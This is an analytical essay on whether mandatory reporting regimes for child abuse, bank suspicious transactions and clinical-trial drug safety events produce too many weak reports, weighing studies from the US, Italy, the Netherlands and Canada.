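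ProPublica cites this study as evidence that universal duties lead to more unfounded reports. The study is weaker evidence than ProPublica suggests, because it found no significant difference in the total number of reports. But its records may understate the law's effect, since they include only reports that agencies accepted. If a universal duty led people to phone in faint suspicions and hotline staff rejected those calls, they would not appear in the data.

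Other comparisons have found small or mixed effects. Palusci and Vandervort (2014), in *Universal reporting laws and child maltreatment report rates in large U.S. counties*, found that a universal duty was associated with more confirmed neglect but not with more confirmed cases of any other type of maltreatment. Ho and colleagues describe a study of changes between 2000 and 2010, in which reports of physical abuse increased under universal duties but the rate of confirmed victims did not.

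Rosenberg, Williams and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on penalties in *Examining Mandated Reporting Policies and Reports Rates and Likelihood of Substantiation*. They compared federal child-abuse data with a database of state policies. They found no direct relationship between penalties for failing to report, or the severity of those penalties, and either the rate of reports or the likelihood that an agency substantiates a report. They also found no direct relationship for universal reporting duties or training requirements.

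This counts against the simple claim that harsher penalties produce many weak reports, but it isn't decisive. Nearly every state has some penalty, so the study had few penalty-free states to compare, and the federal case records again leave out calls that hotlines reject. Prosecutions are also rare, at least in Pennsylvania, so a teacher may not know or care whether the maximum sentence is six months or five years.

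An earlier brief by the same team, Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024), reaches a stronger conclusion than its data support. It relies on the finding that, in states with universal reporting duties or compulsory training, agencies substantiated reports of neglect alone less often than other reports. But neglect may be harder to prove in every state, whatever its reporting policy. The team's 2025 results also reverse the finding for states with compulsory training, where neglect-only reports now appear more likely to be substantiated.

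Canadian evidence gives more support to reporting laws. In *Does mandatory reporting legislation increase contact with child protection*, Tonmyr, Mathews and colleagues (2018) compared the dates of the provinces' reporting laws with child protection contact among people who said they had been maltreated as children. Contact increased as the laws came in, particularly for people who described severe and frequent maltreatment. The study comes closer to measuring sensitivity, which counts of substantiated reports can't do. But much else changed in Canada over the same half-century, and Tonmyr and colleagues consider it an open question whether the laws improved children's lives.

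### What does "unsubstantiated" mean?

People who want fewer investigations distrust substantiation, and so do people who want more, for opposite reasons. NCCPR's *Latest federal data show significant decline in child abuse fatalities* (2026), published by an advocacy group that opposes unnecessary removals of children, objects that a substantiated report only means a caseworker thought the allegation slightly more likely true than false, so some confirmed reports would be wrong. Child Welfare Monitor, whose concern is that agencies now intervene too little, argues that many unconfirmed reports are true, because parents may lie and a baby can't describe what happened.

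The legal standard for substantiating a report can also change. New York used to require "some credible evidence" and now requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the allegation must be more likely true than not. A caseworker who saw the same bruises and heard the same explanation before and after the change could have to record different findings.

The substantiation rate is a poor guide to how many reports are true. Suppose agencies investigate 1,000 children and confirm maltreatment in 220 cases, close to the national figure in the last row of the table above. Suppose also that investigators wrongly confirm 5% of the children who have not been maltreated. If they recognise 90% of the real cases, there must be 200 real cases, 20 of them among the 780 unsubstantiated ones. If they recognise only half, there must be about 378 real cases, 189 of them unsubstantiated. The same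 22% substantiation rate is therefore consistent with either 20% or 38% of reports being true.

Researchers have tried to get around this by following children after their cases close. Child Welfare Monitor cites five such studies, published between 1994 and 2009, as evidence that a hotline report predicts later reports and a child's development almost as well as a substantiated report does. The five include *Defining maltreatment according to substantiation: Distinction without a difference?*, by Hussey and colleagues, and *Time to Leave Substantiation Behind*, by Kohl, Jonson-Reid and Drake, which used a national sample.

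One explanation is that many unsubstantiated reports concern real maltreatment. But a later report isn't independent evidence, because the same nervous school or hostile relative may call again. Poverty could also lead to both a report and slower development in a child nobody has abused. Help from the agency might also hide a real difference between confirmed victims and other children. In 2023, 56% of confirmed victims received services after the investigation, compared with 20% of other children. If the services work, they would bring the victims' later outcomes closer to the other children's. So the studies give good reason not to count unsubstantiated reports as false, but they don't show how many are true.

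### The cost of a needless investigation

An investigation can do harm even when it ends quickly. Caseworkers question the child, inspect the home and sometimes arrange a physical examination. David Oh, a Philadelphia city councilman, took his son to the hospital after the boy broke his collarbone in martial arts practice. A hospital social worker said she had no choice but to report the injury, and the city investigated the family before deciding the report was unfounded.

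The consequences can be much worse. ProPublica describes another Philadelphia case in which a hospital reported a mother after her newborn tested positive for opioids. She told a judge that she had taken a Percocet for pain late in pregnancy. The city's lawyer acknowledged having no reason to believe her children were in danger, but the judge had all five removed, and another judge ordered their return only eight months later. The hospital had reported a real test result, so the mistake was mostly in the response to it.

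Poor and Black families bear more of these burdens. Researchers estimate that more than half of Black children in the United States will be the subject of an investigation before they turn 18, nearly double the rate for white children. In a 2020 Philadelphia study, Black children made up 42% of the child population and about 66% of reports, so they were reported about 2.7 times as often as other children. Some of the gap may reflect hardship that makes real neglect more likely. But Raz notes that clinicians over-report poor and minority families and under-report white and privileged ones, so differences in real risk probably don't explain the whole gap.

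False alarms can also cause abuse to be missed, because families who fear being reported may avoid doctors and others who could notice a child's injury. The sociologist Kelley Fong interviewed dozens of poor mothers in Rhode Island and Connecticut, and some avoided seeking public assistance for fear that a professional would report them.

States have begun to discourage weak reports. Texas and Arkansas banned anonymous calls shortly before the 2024 federal fiscal year, and referrals then fell by 6% in Texas and 10% in Arkansas. New York's governor has signed a similar ban. Other states have rewritten their training so that teachers don't mistake poverty for neglect, or have opened "warmlines" that families can call for help without an abuse allegation. It isn't clear from referral counts alone whether the calls that stopped were mostly false alarms, and Child Welfare Monitor cites research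 suggesting that anonymous reports save lives.

### Too many reports and too few

Most maltreatment probably never reaches an agency, however many reports are false alarms. *Protocolized abuse screening to decrease provider bias*, a paper on hospital screening, cites a Centers for Disease Control estimate that one in seven American children, or about 143 per 1,000, experienced abuse or neglect in 2021. In 2024, agencies looked into the circumstances of about 41 children per 1,000 and identified 7 victims per 1,000. Even if all 41 were victims, agencies would have reached fewer than a third of the estimated total. The comparison is rough because the survey estimate may include acts that state law doesn't count as abuse, but small differences in definition couldn't explain such a large gap.

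Harsher penalties would do little about much of this gap. *Educating early childhood care and education providers to improve knowledge and attitudes*, a trial of training for nursery staff, explains that many cases stay out of official counts because nobody discloses them. Physicians also fail to report many cases, although their reports have historically been among the most likely to be confirmed. In the surveys Raz summarises, doctors often stayed silent because they failed to recognise the children at risk or didn't trust the agency to respond well, and a larger fine wouldn't improve either doctors' ability to recognise abuse or the agency's competence.

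A system can over-report some families and under-report others. Suppose that a city has 10,000 poorer children and 10,000 richer ones, that 500 in each group are maltreated, and that reporters are quick to suspect the poorer families.

| | Poorer children | Richer children | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Real cases reported | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| False alarms | 1,900 | 190 | 2,090 |
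| Misses | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Precision | 14% | 34% | 16% |

In this invented city, five out of six reports are false alarms, and reporters still miss most of the abuse. Requiring everyone to report more would uncover more cases among richer children, but would also send even more investigators to poorer families who have done nothing wrong. Requiring everyone to report less would spare some of those families but miss more abuse. The city could reduce both kinds of error only by helping reporters recognise abuse better or getting them all to apply the same threshold to everyone.

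Critics of Kentucky's hotline also say both that it screens out reports it should accept and that it accepts reports it should screen out. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, a memorandum adopted in October 2026, lists among the common criticisms that the agency's screening criteria are narrower than the law and that its neglect screening fails to distinguish poverty from neglect. Another criticism is that the agency doesn't link repeated reports. Without those links, it loses one of the main benefits of weak reports, which is that several together can reveal a pattern.

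### How much of this is fear?

Some reporters have admitted that they called to protect themselves. Haven Evans, who worked at Pennsylvania's hotline in 2015, told ProPublica that many mandatory reporters said they were calling because of the new law and its higher penalties. The head of Philadelphia's child welfare agency also said that educators felt unable to help struggling families themselves because they feared criminal charges if they didn't call. Neither gave a number, so defensive calls could have been a twentieth of the new reports or half of them.

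However, almost all the professionals Fong interviewed said they had reported a family to help it. This explanation is plausible, since a teacher with a hungry pupil, for example, may not know whom else to call. But people may also prefer to give a researcher a kind motive rather than a selfish one.

Uncertainty about the law also affects reporting. Benjamin Levi, a paediatrician who designs training for reporters, says that courses usually fail to explain what "reasonable suspicion" means. *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens, Levi and colleagues, 2022) compared paediatricians in the United States with those in Germany, which has no mandatory reporting law, and concluded that inconsistencies within individual doctors influenced reporting more than legislation did. If a doctor's threshold shifts from one judgement to the next, she will report some weak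 cases and miss some strong ones even if she does not fear prosecution.

Members of the public may not know enough about their duty to fear it. *A statewide study of the public's knowledge of child abuse reporting laws* (2016) surveyed 509 adults in a state where everyone must report and found mixed understanding of the rules. Reporters also hear advice that would lower their threshold for reporting even without a threat of punishment. Benita Williams, a former operations director of Philadelphia's agency, tells professionals who are unsure to report anyway and let the agency screen the case.

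The evidence therefore shows that some reports are defensive, but not that fear of penalties accounts for most of the unsubstantiated ones. To measure how many it accounts for, researchers would need a state that changed only its penalties for failing to report. Pennsylvania could have provided such a test if it had raised its penalties and redefined abuse in different years.

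## Do fearful banks file worse reports?

Banks provide a better test of how fear affects reporting than Pennsylvania's reforms do. Regulators discipline some banks and not others, and in Italy the agency that receives the reports also rates each one. Researchers there can compare how a bank's reports change after a reprimand with how other banks' reports change over the same months.

### From software alert to police search

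Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $9,500 in cash on each of three days in one week. US banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the government, so the bank's monitoring software flags the deposits as possible structuring, which means splitting up cash to avoid that requirement. An analyst checks the account's history. If she can't find an innocent explanation, the bank sends FinCEN a SAR describing what looked wrong, and FinCEN adds it to a database that 464 agencies can search. The report may sit there until a tax investigator looks up the owner's name two years later.

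Analysts close most alerts without filing a SAR. The Bank Policy Institute, a bank lobby, surveyed 19 of its members for *Getting to Effectiveness*. Those banks reported reviewing about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filing about 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. They employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this and related compliance work. A nervous bank can lower its reporting threshold by setting the software to flag more or by telling analysts to file when in doubt.

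Filings have grown steadily. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 4.3 million SARs in fiscal 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, from banks and other firms such as casinos and money transmitters. In 2000, deposit-taking institutions filed 163,000.

FinCEN also received 21.5 million currency transaction reports in fiscal 2025, more than four for every SAR. The law requires these reports for cash transactions above $10,000, and they are numerous because a lot of ordinary business crosses that threshold. A bank makes no judgement in filing them, so fear should not change what it files. Adding them to the SARs would greatly exaggerate how much reporting could be defensive.

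The cash reports do make laundering more cumbersome, as Takáts points out, because criminals have to break up their deposits to avoid them, and a bank can notice this "structuring". In the lobby's survey, banks that sorted their alerts by type said 18% concerned structuring.

### How many reports are useful?

Critics of the system most often quote a figure from the same survey. Among banks that kept records, investigators followed up with the bank on a median of 4% of SARs, compared with an average of 0.44% of cash reports. The Bank Policy Institute represents banks that would like lighter rules, and its figures cover only large banks that track such inquiries. The figures also leave out cases in which the report already contained everything the investigator needed.

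FinCEN, which has an interest in showing that the reports are valuable, publishes figures on how investigators use them. The criminal branch of the Internal Revenue Service handles tax crime. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of the investigations it opened began with a report filed under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind both SARs and cash reports. Of those investigations, 89.3% began with a SAR, so SARs started about 10.4% of all the investigations the branch opened that year. Some commentators have misread the 89.3% as the share of all tax-crime investigations that begin with a SAR.

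Cash reports started another 9.2% of the investigations that began with a filing. Since there were more than four times as many cash reports as SARs, a SAR was roughly 40 times as likely to start a tax-crime case. This figure is approximate because some cases will have started from older filings. Investigators may also read SARs more closely. But the difference suggests that a bank's suspicion is still much more informative than a fixed rule, even if banks file many SARs defensively.

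Another official figure is less impressive than it sounds because it lacks a comparison group. In 88.6% of the tax-crime cases opened that year, the main suspect appeared in at least one Bank Secrecy Act filing. But in 66.8% of cases the suspect appeared in a cash report, and an honest owner of a busy restaurant might appear in dozens of those reports. FinCEN doesn't give the share of similar people who appear in filings without being suspects.

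The FBI's numbers have a similar problem. The FBI linked 38.8% of its active complex financial crime investigations, and 15.1% of its active international terrorism investigations, to SARs or cash reports. But only about 20,000 SARs, equal to 0.4% of a year's filings, named suspects in the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists. Reports are therefore linked to a large share of serious FBI cases, even though very few of them involve one.

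### The reports as an archive

Defenders of the system see the reports as an archive and say it is a mistake to judge them by how many are followed up. An investigator who already has a suspect can search for the name and may find that three banks in different cities noticed something odd, though no single report would have justified an investigation. The banks may never hear that their reports helped.

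Users searched the archive more than 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. All but 2.5 million searches came from federal agencies that have built the data into their own systems, where some searches may well be automatic. Tax-crime investigators searched the data in 94% of their cases.

The few cases that FinCEN describes in more detail suggest that investigators use reports in bulk. In 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's annual awards, investigators had reviewed 16,172 reports, or about 440 per case. These are hand-picked successes, but a 4% follow-up rate would badly understate the value of reports used in this way.

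Grouping reports by person can also make a large number of them manageable. Aziani and Nazzari (2023), in *What Do Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture?*, cite a study of the 9,580 reports that the Dutch authorities received from 1994 to 1996. Just 179 people appeared in 89% of them.

Signal dilution can still happen in an archive, though it does less damage there. Suppose banks have filed reports on 40% of criminals and 2% of everyone else. When a detective looks up a suspect and finds a report, the odds that he is guilty rise 20-fold. Now suppose nervous banks lower their threshold and report 60% of criminals and 10% of everyone else. A report then raises the odds only sixfold. But the detective now finds a report on 60% of her guilty suspects instead of 40%, and she can read it to see how strong it is.

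The archive is much less helpful to an investigator who has no suspect and is searching the reports for one. She has to pick promising reports out of millions, and every weak one makes that harder. The tax-crime figures suggest that this use is less common, since investigators searched the data in nearly all their cases but only about one case in ten started from a SAR.

In a FinCEN survey of people who use its search tool, 91% said the data were valuable for detecting or deterring crime, and 86% had used them to open a new investigation or examination. About 1,400 people responded. FinCEN warns that the response rate was low and that it did not check whether respondents were typical of all users. People who find the data useless may have been less likely to respond.

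The archive also contains reports on people who have done nothing wrong. Takáts mentions that Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, was once the subject of a false money-laundering report.

### American fines and prosecutions

Takáts looked for signs of "crying wolf" in American data from after 1996, when SARs began. Fines and restitution payments for laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN began fining firms for not filing SARs in 2002, and its fines grew from $0.1 million that year to $35 million in 2004. Filings by deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Meanwhile, federal money-laundering prosecutions rose until 1999 and then fell.

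Takáts's model predicts this pattern when fines are too high, but other explanations fit just as well. The data are a handful of yearly figures for one country, with no comparison group. FinCEN's fines began three years after prosecutions peaked, so they can't have caused the first part of the decline, although other penalties were rising earlier. Takáts also has to assume that the amount of laundering stayed the same, citing estimates that the underground economy held steady at around 8% or 9% of GDP. Hidden activity is too hard to measure for these estimates to rule out a modest fall in laundering.

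The count of prosecutions may also have missed much of what the reports achieved, because Takáts counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence. If a SAR led police to a fraudster and prosecutors treated the fraud as the main crime, the case would not appear. The omission could be large, since Aziani and Nazzari found that about 88% of the new criminal proceedings prompted by suspicion reports from banks and others in Italy concerned crimes other than money laundering.

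Takáts has better evidence about motives. In 2005 FinCEN warned that banks were increasingly convinced they could avoid scrutiny by filing more reports, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". According to Takáts, the criminal prosecution of AmSouth Bank, which paid $50 million for failing to file SARs, alarmed the industry because so many authorities seemed able to punish a bank. FinCEN's warning is good evidence that banks filed defensively, but it includes no estimate of how common this was.

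### Did Italian banks cry wolf?

Two groups of researchers studied Italian banks in adjacent periods and reached nearly opposite conclusions. The banks send their reports to the central bank's financial intelligence unit, which analyses them and passes them to the police.

Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues studied Italy's 2009 reform, which replaced fixed reporting criteria with the banks' own judgement. They used figures from 103 provinces for 2009 to 2012 and national figures on what the intelligence unit did with the reports. Filings rose relative to the volume of banking, and for a year or two the unit dismissed more of them or fell behind in processing them. The researchers concluded that banks had lowered their threshold for reporting and were probably over-reporting.

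| Year | Reports received but not analysed | Analysed laundering reports that the unit dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 8% | 8% |
| 2009 | 12% | 21% |
| 2010 | 28% | 13% |
| 2011 | 37% | 4% |
| 2012 | 8% | 5% |

The first column measures a backlog, which could grow because banks filed more reports of the same quality. The second is closer to a measure of false alarms. It nearly tripled in 2009, but by 2011 it was lower than before the reform. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute the later improvement to a new computer system at the intelligence unit, which also increased its staff from 97 to 121. If so, the dismissal rate depends on the unit's methods as well as on the banks' reports, and we can't safely blame the banks for the earlier rise. Some of the reports dismissed in 2009 may also date from before the reform.

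The provincial figures add little evidence. The reform applied to every bank at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and the researchers say their regressions don't show cause and effect. They couldn't observe the banks' threshold, so they inferred it from the number of reports per recorded crime, which makes it hardly surprising that provinces with a lower inferred threshold had more reports.

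The paper's text and results table also disagree about laundering. According to the text, laundering fell as the threshold rose, but the table has the opposite sign in all three versions of the calculation. By the paper's own rules, the combination in the table would suggest that the threshold was above the level that deters the most laundering, whereas banks that cry wolf would be expected to have a threshold below that level.

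*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) has much better data. It covers 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, when regulators inspected 325 of them and took some disciplinary action against 192. For each inspected bank, it compares reports in the quarter before the inspection with those in the quarter after, then compares that change with the change at similar uninspected banks. This removes the effect of anything that affected all banks alike, such as a new law or a crime wave.

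Inspections made banks file about 3.6 more reports a quarter, an increase of 18%. The intelligence unit rates every report for risk from 0 to 5, so the researchers could check the quality of the extra reports. Reports rated 3 or above rose by about 1.7 a quarter, and lower-rated reports rose by about 1.6. The share of all reports rated 3 or above rose by about 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 9, so a small decline in quality is possible but a large one is very unlikely.

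Nearly all of the increase came from banks that regulators disciplined, with anything from a letter of reprimand to a proposed fine. Inspections that led to no discipline had no clear effect. So pressure from regulators makes banks file more reports, but in this case the additional reports were about as good as the old ones.

One result does look defensive. Italian banks also rate their own reports for risk, and after an inspection the share they rated high-risk rose by about 7 percentage points, while the intelligence unit's ratings showed no clear change. Gara and colleagues suggest that either the banks had worked harder and sincerely believed they were finding riskier transactions, or they wanted to look as if they had. The second explanation fits a bank that fears being blamed for rating a case low-risk and turning out to be wrong.

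In the published version of the study, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2024) also looked at whether reports led to investigative follow-up. Again, the increase was not concentrated among low-quality reports. They found some evidence that inspected banks had both tried harder and become better at screening transactions.

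### Why the Italian studies differ

The study of inspections is the stronger of the two because it has a comparison group and a direct rating of each report. But it addresses a different question. The 2009 reform gave every bank a vaguer rule and left it to guess what regulators wanted, whereas a reprimanded bank learns what it has been missing. The reprimand may also frighten the bank, but the results can't separate the effect of fear from the effect of that information.

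It also matters that these banks were filing few reports to begin with. The median bank in the study filed only two a quarter, and many filed none. In Takáts's model, heavier penalties help as long as they are still getting a bank to monitor customers it would otherwise neglect. Many of these Italian banks were probably still monitoring too little. The result is therefore compatible with his theory, but it gives no reason to expect the same from a large American bank that already files tens of thousands of reports and knows how much TD Bank paid for filing too few.

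Comparing one bank with another can also miss two effects. If news of a reprimand spreads, uninspected banks may start to file more reports too, and the study would then underestimate the effect of pressure. If extra reports slow down the intelligence unit, the delay affects reports from inspected and uninspected banks alike, so the comparison would not show the harm.

### Fewer reports in the Netherlands

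The Netherlands is the usual example of a country that escaped the problem. Unger and van Waarden found that after it gave banks more freedom to judge for themselves in 2005, reports from everyone except money-transfer firms halved, from 50,631 that year to 25,093 in 2007. Banks' administrative costs fell by about 20%. The intelligence unit judged 48% of the banks' reports in 2007 to be truly suspicious, compared with 7% of those from dealers in goods such as cars and diamonds.

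Unger and van Waarden credit Dutch legal culture, in which regulators prefer to persuade and educate firms, whereas American regulators rely on harsh sanctions. Dutch firms also report transactions that are merely "unusual", and a government agency decides which are suspicious. A Dutch bank may therefore worry less about making that judgment itself.

Reports also declined because the government raised the threshold for automatically reporting certain transactions from €10,000 to €15,000 when it gave banks more discretion. The higher threshold alone would have removed many reports, even if banks had remained just as fearful. But the total including money transfers rose to 214,040 in 2007, mainly because two large transfer companies had come under the reporting duty.

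The evidence that quality improved is weak. The 48% figure is for a single year, so it can't show a change. Unger and van Waarden also point out that the Netherlands had relatively more laundering convictions than the United States, but the two countries have very different courts, and the comparison doesn't show that Dutch reports got better after 2005. The decline didn't last either, as the Dutch central bank, DNB, has since described a sharp rise in banks' reports as they worked harder to comply with the law.

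### Worse reports, or less information?

When banks file more reports, the authorities can learn more even if the average quality falls, as long as the total includes more useful reports and the police can find them.

In Italy, the number of reports that the Economic Crime Police analysed each year rose more than sevenfold from 2009 to 2020, from 18,714 to 137,212, according to Aziani and Nazzari. The number of people the authorities reported to prosecutors for laundering only doubled, from 1,161 to 2,300. Over the period, about one report in 19 helped an investigation already under way, and one in 100 led to new criminal proceedings. Aziani and Nazzari take the slower growth in results as tentative support for crying wolf.

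They also compare 2012, when the police analysed 17,245 reports and found 71% of them relevant, with 2017, when the police analysed 147,436 and found 19% relevant. Precision fell steeply, but these figures imply that the number of relevant reports rose from about 12,000 to 28,000.

Even the fall in precision may not be due to the banks. In 2012 the police processed 28% as many reports as they received, and in 2017 they processed 157%, because they were clearing a backlog. If they had processed the most promising reports first, the share of weak ones would have risen as they cleared the backlog, even if banks' standards had never changed. The police also began to sort reports differently in 2014, so "relevant" may have a slightly different meaning in the two years. Aziani and Nazzari themselves suggest limited police capacity as an alternative explanation.

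In Italy, the number of money-laundering investigations triggered by reports fell from 143 in 2010 to 66 in 2014, although the police were carrying out more such investigations overall. This is the best sign in the Italian data that more reporting can leave the authorities with less useful information. But the figures cover only laundering, which is a small part of what the reports uncover, and they include the years when most reports were waiting in a queue.

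The claim that banks file defensively has good support from the American regulator's own account and from the way Italian banks respond to discipline, but nobody has measured what share of reports it explains. Average quality plausibly falls as filings grow, though the only study that isolates pressure on individual banks found no such fall. This evidence doesn't establish that fear reduces the total amount of useful information in the reports. The Italian backlog does show that a recipient can fall far behind when filings grow faster than its staff. Good reports are then delayed as long as bad ones unless somebody can tell them apart.

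## Why are drug-safety reports both too many and too few?

Drug regulators often can't tell a good safety report from a bad one by reading it. If a 75-year-old has a heart attack while taking a new drug, the report can be accurate in every detail and still not show whether the drug caused it. Regulators therefore complain less about false reports than about uninformative ones, which describe real events but don't help anyone judge the drug.

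Most of these complaints concern clinical trials. Once a drug is on sale, regulators ask people to report almost anything, and they worry mainly that too few people do.

### Trial reports and reports on marketed drugs

In a trial, the sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, must send urgent reports to the FDA. Investigators, the doctors who run the trial at each hospital, must tell the sponsor about serious events, and the sponsor decides which ones to pass on. An event still requires an urgent report only if it is serious, it is unexpected and some evidence links it to the drug, according to Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances for sponsors and investigators*. An event is unexpected if the brochure that investigators receive doesn't list it. The sponsor has 15 days to send an urgent report, or 7 if the event was fatal or life-threatening.

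The sponsor must also tell every other investigator testing the drug. At the US National Institutes of Health, all these reports also go to an ethics board, under NIH's *Guidance on submitting IND safety reports to the IRB*. A needless report about one patient can therefore take up hundreds of people's time.

Manufacturers must report suspected side effects of drugs on sale, most clinicians may choose whether to, and patients can report them too. The European Medicines Agency asks anyone who suspects a side effect to report it, even if the cause is unclear or the package leaflet already lists the effect (*Reporting suspected side effects*, 2026). In an American trial, either circumstance would normally be a reason not to send an urgent report. VAERS, the American vaccine database, also accepts reports from anyone, whether or not they think the vaccine caused the problem.

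In March 2026 the FDA replaced FAERS, the American database for drug reports, with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which also displays the VAERS reports. Companies' reporting duties stayed the same, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The FDA says the seven older databases cost about $37 million a year to run, or roughly $6 for each report they took in. That figure excludes the time people spend writing and analysing reports, but it suggests that a weak report costs very little to store.

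### Why one heart attack proves little

Suppose 2,000 elderly patients join a trial in which half take a drug and half take a placebo. After two years, 36 patients on the drug and 20 on the placebo have had heart attacks. If the drug had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in only about 3% of such trials, so the comparison is a reason to worry. The drug may have caused about 16 of the 36 heart attacks, but nobody can tell which ones because they look just like the others.

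If the sponsor sends the FDA a separate report on each of the 36, the FDA sees a series of heart attacks in elderly people. It can't tell whether 36 is a lot, because none of the reports includes how many people in the placebo group had one. Hiring more staff to read the reports wouldn't help. A diligent reader of bank reports, by contrast, can often find the strong ones.

If a disease like Stevens-Johnson syndrome normally affects two people in a million each year, 1,000 patients should produce about 0.004 cases in two years, so a single case is enough to justify a report. Other events, such as a ruptured tendon, aren't commonly caused by drugs but are rare in most patients. FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021), a draft of the agency's current guidance, says that one or more of these cases can justify a report.

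### A rule that failed to cut reports

In 2010 the FDA changed its trial rules to stop sponsors from reporting single cases with little sign that the drug was the cause. It thought sponsors might have been over-reporting such cases, which made real dangers slower or harder to detect (FDA, *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements*, 2010). Except in unusual cases, sponsors also had to stop sending urgent reports of the outcomes a trial was measuring, such as heart attacks in a trial of a drug meant to prevent them. At the same time, the FDA required urgent reports when pooled studies suggested a significant risk, or when a known serious reaction happened more often than the sponsor had said it would.

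The FDA expected the new rule to cut the number of urgent reports by about 90%, according to CTTI (2015), a summary of an expert meeting organised by the partly FDA-funded Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative. The number didn't fall. *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (Jarow, Casak and colleagues, 2016) found that the FDA office for cancer and blood diseases received an average of 17,686 reports a year from 2006 to 2014, and that the number for each drug under test rose slightly after the rule.

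They also audited a random sample of 160 reports that sponsors sent to the office in 2015. Only 38 passed all three tests for an urgent report. Of those, 16 described events that patients like these often have anyway, so a single case gave little information about the drug. That left 22 informative reports, or 14%. The other 86% were uninformative or should not have gone to the FDA as urgent reports. The most common fault, found in 54% of the reports, was that the event was already on the list of known side effects, according to Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*.

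If the same share held for a typical year, the office received about 2,400 informative reports and 15,000 others. But the sample had only 160 reports, so the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 20%. The people who judged the reports also worked for the agency that had to read them. Cancer patients are very ill and have many serious events whatever they take, so other trials may produce a higher share of informative reports.

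The audit also doesn't show that the FDA missed a danger because of the volume. Investigators and patient advocates at the CTTI meeting said the number of reports made it hard to pick out what mattered for their patients. They receive the reports, so their testimony is credible, but nobody there estimated how much they had missed.

### Why did sponsors keep sending them?

Fear was one reason sponsors reported too much. CTTI (2016) surveyed 28 people who worked for sponsors and 201 who worked at trial sites, and interviewed 20 people at length. Sponsors feared that the FDA would inspect them if they seemed to report too little. They also feared that, in a lawsuit, a court might think a company was hiding something if it had disagreed with an investigator who blamed the drug for an event. The published version of the research, *Sponsors' and investigative staffs' perceptions of the current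 investigational new drug safety* (Perez, Archdeacon and colleagues, 2017), lists fear of regulators as one of sponsors' three greatest challenges, along with differences between countries' rules and the difficulty of deciding what caused an event.

The foreign rules matter because large trials usually run in several countries. Under the FDA's rule, the sponsor decides whether the drug may have caused an event. The international guideline recommends a report if either the sponsor or the investigator thinks the drug may have caused it. A company that wants one procedure worldwide will tend to adopt the broader test. Many companies were also reluctant to overrule a doctor who had seen the patient. British trial staff interviewed for *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making* also described inconsistencies between regulators and between sponsors.

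Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, thought anxiety was only part of the explanation. In *A Fresh Perspective from the FDA on the Final IND Safety Reporting*, an interview published by WCG, a company that sells safety-reporting software, he says the main reason is that the analysis is hard, especially for a small company with no safety experts. This may be true of the reports of heart attacks. Fear or habit seems a better explanation for the reports of known side effects, since checking whether a brochure lists an event rarely takes much expertise.

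The threshold formula also helps explain why the rule failed. The FDA told sponsors to send fewer weak reports, but it didn't add consequences for sending them or make withholding them less risky. When the interviewer asked whether sponsors who kept ignoring the rule would face consequences, Temple replied that the FDA first needed a better idea of what it was receiving. Sponsors also suspected that FDA inspectors were more conservative than the officials who wrote the policy. Bank compliance officers have a similar worry about examiners.

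However, some companies cut their reports sharply while the law stayed the same. Merck told the CTTI meeting that it had reduced them by 90%, and Eli Lilly reported a cut of 50% to 80%. Merck recruited physicians who supported the change, reviewed its past reports and trained staff on how much evidence of causation a report needs. Companies that made the change also began treating an event as unrelated to the drug if there was too little information to judge it. Fear of the FDA evidently didn't force every company to over-report, but these figures don't show whether the companies also held back reports that mattered.

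Many other sponsors believed they had improved. Those surveyed commonly said they had cut individual reports by 40% to 75%, which is hard to reconcile with the FDA's count. The survey was voluntary, so it may have attracted unusually conscientious companies, or the sponsors may have misjudged their own progress. Staff at the trial sites had noticed no real drop in the number of reports over the previous year.

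### Comparing groups instead of cases

The FDA issued its final guidance for sponsors on 16 December 2025, fifteen years after the rule. The agency asks sponsors to plan how they will look for dangers, and to pool data on common events such as heart attacks instead of reporting them one by one. RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025), a summary by a professional body for quality assurance, describes reducing over-reporting as one of the guidance's aims.

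Blinding complicates pooling. In most trials, neither the patients nor the staff know who is taking the drug, so somebody has to break the blind to compare the two groups. If that information leaks, it may change how doctors treat patients or judge their symptoms. Sponsors can instead use a "trigger". They predict how many heart attacks the whole trial should produce, count the total without looking at who took what, and compare the groups only if the total is well above the prediction. In the example above, a sponsor that predicted 40 heart attacks would compare the groups after seeing 56.

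According to FDA (2025), the official notice of the guidance, the final version reduces the need to break the blind and adds advice for small programmes and rare diseases. Small trials are a problem for pooling. In a trial a tenth of the size, with 4 heart attacks on the drug and 2 on the placebo, the difference could easily be chance. Pooling also takes time, because a danger has to harm several patients before a comparison can reveal it. Temple himself said it was open to debate how strong the difference must be before a sponsor reports it.

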